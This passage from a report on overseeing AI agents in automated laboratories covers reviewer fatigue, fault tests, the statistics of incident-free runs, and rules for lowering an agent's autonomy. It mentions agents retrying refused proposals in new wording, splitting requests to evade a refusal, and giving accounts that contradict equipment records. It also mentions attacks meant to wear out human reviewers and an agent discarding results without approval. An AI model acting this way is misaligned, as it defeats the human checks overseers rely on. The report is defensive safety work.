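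The argument for requiring a prediction is stronger than the direct evidence for it, and the requirement has a drawback. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Requiring a prediction creates the same extra work. This is reasonable for the 20 or so approvals a year that the laboratory reserves for people, but it would be a burden on every run.

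Planted errors can keep a reviewer alert as well as measure how much she catches. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The chemist reviewing the agent's nightly requests for hotter runs would see an unsafe one only about every seven weeks. Planting 20 errors would raise the share of unsafe requests from 1 in 33 to about 1 in 10.

Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. The laboratory can lessen this problem by telling the chemist that some requests are fake and identifying each one as soon as she answers. It should never plant a fault in equipment that is running. But she may still get better at spotting the kinds of error her colleagues invent without getting better at spotting real ones.

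### Limits on workload, practice and being on call

A limit on requests should prevent some of the decline seen in the Claude Code test, where testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many requests. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so a limit wouldn't make them good reviewers. How the system behaves at the limit matters more than the exact number. If the limit is ten requests a day and the chemist has already answered ten, the system should treat her as unavailable and keep the agent inside the approved envelope until the next day.

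This default also protects against deliberate attempts to wear her out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An agent may also wear her out without any bad intent. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so the chemist could meet the same proposal five times in different words. Her refusal should cover every action with the same result, such as any run above a certain temperature, however the agent describes it.

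Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. The chemist could run one familiar reaction a month herself, with all the interlocks working. That would take 12 of the year's 3,000 runs and remind her how the mixture normally warms. The comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators shows that skill matters, but not how much practice is enough.

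A simulator can let operators practise handling rare faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real experiment. It can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should practise working out what is wrong as well as following instructions. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so seldom have to intervene.

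Alerts should go to a named person on call, because members of a group may each assume that someone else has answered. That person should know the current campaign and ideally have read that evening's plan, which partly replaces the half hour operators used to spend in the control room. The alert should start with what has changed since she last looked. Someone who was up at three in the morning shouldn't have to approve a new campaign at nine. These recommendations are mostly common sense, and A-Lab's arrangement shows only that remote recovery at night is practical, since Scientific American doesn't report how often it works.

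### The case for less review

If people are this unreliable, perhaps laboratories should ask them less often. Anthropic made this argument when it replaced manual approval with automatic review as the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It says that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and lets agents work longer without interruption. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also support asking people less often on tasks where the AI is better. Bainbridge had already called it impossible for a person to check a computer that decides faster and uses more information than they can.

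This argument is convincing for routine requests. A program is better than a tired chemist at checking whether a feed rate is within its limit, and she gains nothing by confirming it.

The case for automated review is much weaker for new hazards. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the test used computer commands. A developer can collect far more examples of those than a laboratory has of dangerous reactions, yet the classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers were also answering a stream of separate requests, which is where people seem to do worst, so their 13.6% result is weak evidence of how a chemist would do with an hour and a complete plan.

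An AI reviewer may not be a good judge of experiments either. In the early rounds of the protein project, a second language model scored GPT-5's designs, but Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that high scores went with better results. The scores rated scientific quality, so they aren't evidence of how well such a reviewer would recognise a hazard. Even an accurate AI reviewer can't give the approvals that the laboratory reserves for people.

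Requiring fewer manual approvals can also leave room for better supervision. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. That works in programming, where a user can often undo a bad change. In the laboratory, it is safe only for actions that the chemist can still stop or reverse by the time she notices a problem.

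## Testing the arrangement and changing the degree of autonomy

In the hypothetical reactor, the interlocks, alarms and on-call chemist could each work on their own but fail together. For example, the interlock might close the feed correctly while the alarm goes to a phone number the chemist no longer uses. A laboratory should therefore test the whole chain, from the fault to the operator's response, before relying on it. It should also decide beforehand what counts as a pass, because people who have spent months building a system can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

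### From simulation to live runs

The tests should start where a failure can't hurt anyone and end with the real reaction. For the invented reactor, they might look like this.

| Test | What the laboratory does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Sends requests that each row of the authority table should accept, hold or refuse | Every request gets the right treatment |
| Harmless materials | Fills the reactor with water and imitates the reaction's heat with an electric heater | The amounts and temperatures match the simulation |
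| Deliberate faults | Stops the coolant, switches off the stirrer or lifts a thermometer out of the water | The feed closes in time and the right alarm sounds |
| Unanswered alarm | Arranges for nobody to reply | Cooling lasts as long as the real mixture would need it |
| Lost connection | Unplugs the network during a feed | The reactor reaches its safe state and repeats no command |
| Emergency stop | Presses the button with the pump at full speed | The feed stops, the coolant keeps running, and the agent can't release the stop |
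| Supervised live runs | Runs the real reaction in small quantities while the chemist watches | Every reading stays within the predicted range |

*Safe-SDL* recommends checking the simulation itself by comparing its predictions with what the equipment later does. If the two keep differing, either the simulation is wrong or a sensor is failing, and the laboratory may have to restrict the system until it knows which.

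Water is good for testing hoses and timing, but it can behave quite differently from the real liquid. In Genentech's pilot of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude settled on a pipetting rate of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots by the IT company noze. A pump that passes with water therefore needs another test with a harmless liquid as thick as the real mixture.

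A fault test should continue after the system's first response, because that response may make the problem worse. When bubbles caused errors at Genentech, Claude first responded by retrying in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The laboratory should also create each fault at several points in the run, since a stirrer failure is far more serious halfway through the feed than before the feed starts.

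When nobody answers an alarm, the system should wait safely, and it should not act on a reply that comes too late. If the agent requests approval at 3 a.m. to restart the feed and the chemist approves at 7, the request should have expired, because the vessel may have changed. At QuEra, a quantum computer company, the agent often waited for confirmation before actions it assessed as even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night. The team preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough.

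A lost connection can make a command run twice. Suppose the agent tells the pump to add 5 millilitres, the pump does so, and the network fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent may assume the command was lost and send it again. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each command an identifier so that the software can recognise a repeat. To test this safeguard, the laboratory can unplug the network cable just after the pump starts and weigh the liquid delivered.

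Pressing an emergency stop doesn't always stop everything at once. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for a plate-handling robot, warns that momentum may keep the arm moving and that the run may not be able to resume. For the reactor, the laboratory should measure how much liquid enters the vessel after someone presses the button. The agent should keep requesting more feed during the test to check that the stop overrides its requests, since University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* requires a robot's emergency stop to override all other functions. A test also lets the laboratory see how the stop works before an emergency, whereas the Toronto group had no occasion to use its emergency stop during the campaign.

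For supervised runs, the University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules* tell users to watch any new code run with a hand on the emergency stop. The chemist should do the same from outside the room.

### Six deliberate faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced deliberate faults in their pilot of the Model Hardware Standard. An AI agent, which Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies as Claude Opus 4.8, ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras through three computers. The six faults were a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an emergency stop that was already active. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

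This is encouraging, but noze rightly calls it a small sample. Even if the six faults had been chosen at random, a system that missed 39% of faults would have a 5% chance of blocking all six. But the researchers chose them, and a check could find each one before the start, so the results don't show what would happen if a plate slipped while the arm was carrying it. The emergency-stop test showed that nothing starts while the stop is active, but not how quickly the stop halts a moving arm.

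In this pilot, the agent's first measurements were unusable because the highest concentration was too strong for the plate reader. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and accepted the second result without asking anyone. That was sensible for a harmless assay. In the invented reactor, discarding a failed run needs the chemist's approval, and a test should confirm that the agent can't skip that approval. Anthropic plans to build more safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and to publish findings when it releases the standard openly.

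### L3-Bench

Zhang and colleagues propose a more systematic test called L3-Bench, for laboratories that adjust an experiment in response to its measurements. It would test a system in normal operation, with noisy or delayed measurements, with a substituted device, and with deliberate faults such as a slipped grip or a communication timeout. They have defined the tasks and measures but have not yet published results or hardware safety statistics, so for now L3-Bench is only a guide to designing tests.

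The proposal is most useful for its four safety measures: how often the system breaks a limit, what share of hazardous actions it intercepts, how often it blocks normal actions, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. A laboratory needs all four. For example, a system that intercepted every hazard but took 20 minutes to close the feed would be too slow for the hypothetical reactor, where only 12 minutes are available.

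Zhang and colleagues also argue that a record without accidents means little unless the reader knows what challenges the system faced. If the coolant never failed during 300 runs, those runs provide no evidence about how the reactor responds to a coolant failure.

### The rule of three

A record without accidents does limit how frequent accidents could be, and a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose every run has the same chance p of an incident, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then

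(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 12 runs a night and 250 nights a year, the reactor would need this long to support each limit.

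| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the incident rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 nights |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 125 nights, or half a year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 nights, or 10 years |

*Safe-SDL* suggests that a system should move from continuous human monitoring to bounded autonomy only after enough incident-free operation to support its safety claims statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations". By the rule of three, 300 clean operations support only the claim that the incident rate is below 1%. That may be good enough for deciding whether to repeat a measurement, but for a decision that could start a fire, it could still mean up to 30 incidents a year in the invented reactor.

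The laboratory should also count whole runs rather than individual operations. AutoDNA carried out about one operation a minute, so it could have completed 300 in five hours without finishing a single experiment. Zhang and colleagues likewise use the complete task as their unit.

Runs on the same night may not be independent. All 12 use the same supply bottles, so if the technician fills the bottles wrongly, all 12 runs are wrong. For that kind of error, 300 runs count as only 25 separate trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 12% of nights instead of 1% of runs.

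A laboratory also can't restart the count after an incident unless it has found and removed the cause. Otherwise, the incident should stay in the total. If the true rate is 1 in 500, each attempt at 1,500 clean runs has a 5% chance of succeeding, so a laboratory that keeps restarting will eventually succeed. With one incident in n runs, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.74/n, so supporting a rate below 1 in 500 takes about 2,370 runs.

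### Evidence that doesn't take ten years

The laboratory can learn faster by counting near misses, such as occasions when an interlock had to close the feed, and separately testing how reliably the interlock works. Suppose it never had to act in 1,500 live runs, and it closed the feed correctly in all of 300 deliberate tests. The chance that a run needs the interlock is then below 1 in 500, and the chance that the interlock fails is below 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the accident rate is below

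1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

Supporting that figure with clean runs alone would take 150,000 runs, or 50 years. The 300 interlock tests would take 25 hours at five minutes each. Confidence in the combined limit is at least 90%, compared with 95% for each separate limit, because either of those could be wrong.

Near misses weaken this evidence but do not make it useless. If the interlock had acted three times in the 1,500 runs, the limit on how often a run needs it would rise to about 1 in 190, and the limit on accidents to about 1 in 19,000. The laboratory could also investigate the three causes before any of them led to an accident.

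The multiplication is invalid if one fault both creates the danger and disables the safeguard. For example, deposits that block the coolant might also jam the flow switch meant to detect the blockage. The calculation also leaves out hazards that the interlock doesn't measure. 300 tests in one week don't show how a valve will perform after two years, so the laboratory should keep testing it at intervals.

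A large fault test can give a quite precise estimate of the failure rate. At QuEra, the finished controller recovered the laser's lock in 695 of 700 deliberate disturbances, which gives a failure rate between about 0.2% and 1.7%. The company ran this blind test separately, after development, with no agent involved. Engineers also need to keep the tests they use to improve an interlock separate from the tests they use to estimate its failure rate.

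### Changes that restart the count

Clean runs are evidence about the arrangement that produced them. Changing that arrangement makes some of the evidence outdated, but rarely all of it.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that usually still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The agent's error rate, its requests for help and the live runs | Interlock and emergency-stop tests |
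| New prompt | The same as for a new model | Interlock and emergency-stop tests |
| New class of reagent | Heat predictions, the operating envelope, the safe state and the live runs | Network and alarm tests |
| Larger scale | Cooling tests, the process safety time and the live runs | Tests of approvals and signed limits |
| New instrument | Fault tests that involve it, and the live runs | The chemist's response times |

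The system also needs retesting after a prompt change. In LABSHIELD, removing the explicit safety constraints from the instructions made the models much less safe, and nobody can reliably tell from reading a prompt which words matter. Repeating six months of runs after a small edit, such as a spelling correction, would be excessive. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the simulation and the fault tests, then have the chemist approve each night's plan for a few weeks.

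A developer may update a model that the laboratory reaches over the internet without the laboratory's knowledge, so the laboratory should use a fixed version where it can, and otherwise stop new runs when the version changes. Laboratories will also add new instruments more often as they become easier to connect. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote its drivers and the software to coordinate them in about eight hours, whereas a vendor usually needs several weeks, but faster installation doesn't shorten the tests.

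### Events that lower autonomy at once

*Safe-SDL* proposes that a system should drop to a lower level automatically after a safety incident or a broken limit. It could advance again only after people had found the root cause and verified the correction. The invented laboratory might apply this to the following events:

- An accident happens, or an interlock has to act during a live run.
- The agent tries to get round a refusal, for example by splitting a large request into smaller ones.
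- The agent ignores an escalation signal, or its account contradicts the equipment's records.
- A safeguard fails a test, or someone finds that a colleague has bypassed it.
- Nobody answers an alarm within the planned response time.
- Part of the log is missing.

One event is enough to lower an agent's autonomy because losing a few nights of work to a mistaken demotion is better than risking the destruction of the room through a mistaken promotion. An ordinary refusal shouldn't count, however, because the checks in Toronto rejected 12 harmless requests, and demoting an agent each time would make its autonomy useless.

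When an event leads to a reduction in the agent's autonomy, the reduction should cover the decisions that the event puts in doubt. If the agent misjudges a feed rate, the chemist can take back control of feed rates and let the agent keep accepting ordinary results. If part of the log is missing, she can't tell which decisions are in doubt, so all of them should need approval. If the reduction comes during a run, the equipment should go to its safe state and start nothing new. Software may lower the agent's autonomy automatically, but raising it changes the authority table, so the chemist and a colleague must sign.

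Strict demotion rules can also discourage people from reporting near misses, which is another reason to have the equipment log them automatically.

### Records for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer should be able to judge the arrangement without taking the laboratory's word for it. She needs the hazard ratings, every signed version of the authority table, and the test plan with the pass marks the laboratory set beforehand. She also needs records of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, because she cannot calculate an incident rate without the total number of runs.

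Zhang and colleagues propose recording, for each action, what the sensors showed, what the agent proposed, what the safety check decided and why, what the device did, and whether a person overrode anything. The record should also identify the versions of the model, software and calibration. When several things go wrong, they would label the failure by the first event that prevented normal completion, so that a fault that triggers a safety stop is recorded as the cause instead of the stop.

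Zhang and colleagues also want the record to include the difference between clocks, because it can obscure the order of events. Suppose the reactor's computer logs that the stirrer stopped at 3:02:10, and the agent's computer logs a request for more feed at 3:02:05. If the two clocks differ by ten seconds, the agent may have made the request after the stirrer stopped.

The records should cover the human part of the arrangement in the same detail. The reviewer should see the chemist's approvals, how long she took to answer, how many planted errors she caught and who was on call. *Safe-SDL* recommends signed, unalterable logs, which prevent a laboratory from changing its records after an accident. To check whether the laboratory has as much evidence as it thinks, the reviewer can choose a few runs at random and try to reconstruct them from the records alone.

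### Promoting the invented reactor's agent

Suppose the reactor has passed all the tests up to the supervised live runs, including 300 interlock tests. The laboratory defines an incident as any time an interlock has to act or the mixture warms to more than 10 degrees above its working temperature. It then expands the agent's autonomy in stages.

| Stage | Who is nearby | What the chemist approves | Clean runs before the next stage |
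|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chemist, outside the room by day | Every run | 24, over three days |
| 2 | A colleague elsewhere in the building overnight | Each night's plan | 300, over 25 nights |
| 3 | Nobody, with the chemist on call | Each night's envelope | 1,500, over 125 nights |
| 4 | Nobody, with the chemist on call | One envelope for the whole campaign | No further promotion |

The 24 daytime runs can show only that the incident rate is below about 12%, so they mainly serve to reveal obvious mistakes. After stage 2, the upper bound is 1%. Combined with the interlock tests, this implies that accidents of the kind the interlocks guard against occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, or about once every three years at worst. The laboratory might accept that rate in an empty building, provided that the technician's own risk is within its limit.

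Reaching stage 4 takes about seven months if nothing goes wrong and nothing changes. If the developer replaces the model every four months and each replacement sends the agent back to stage 2, the agent will spend 25 of each model's 83 nights in stage 2 and never finish stage 3. A laboratory that uses frequently updated models therefore has to get most of its safety from interlocks and fixed limits, which it can leave unchanged when the model is replaced.

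Runs hotter than any reviewed run need a separate count, because ordinary runs provide little evidence about them. At one such request a night, 300 would take more than a year and 1,500 would take six years. Each is also a first attempt at a new temperature, so these runs resemble one another less than ordinary runs do. Even a long clean record would be weak evidence about the next one, so the chemist should keep approving them herself.
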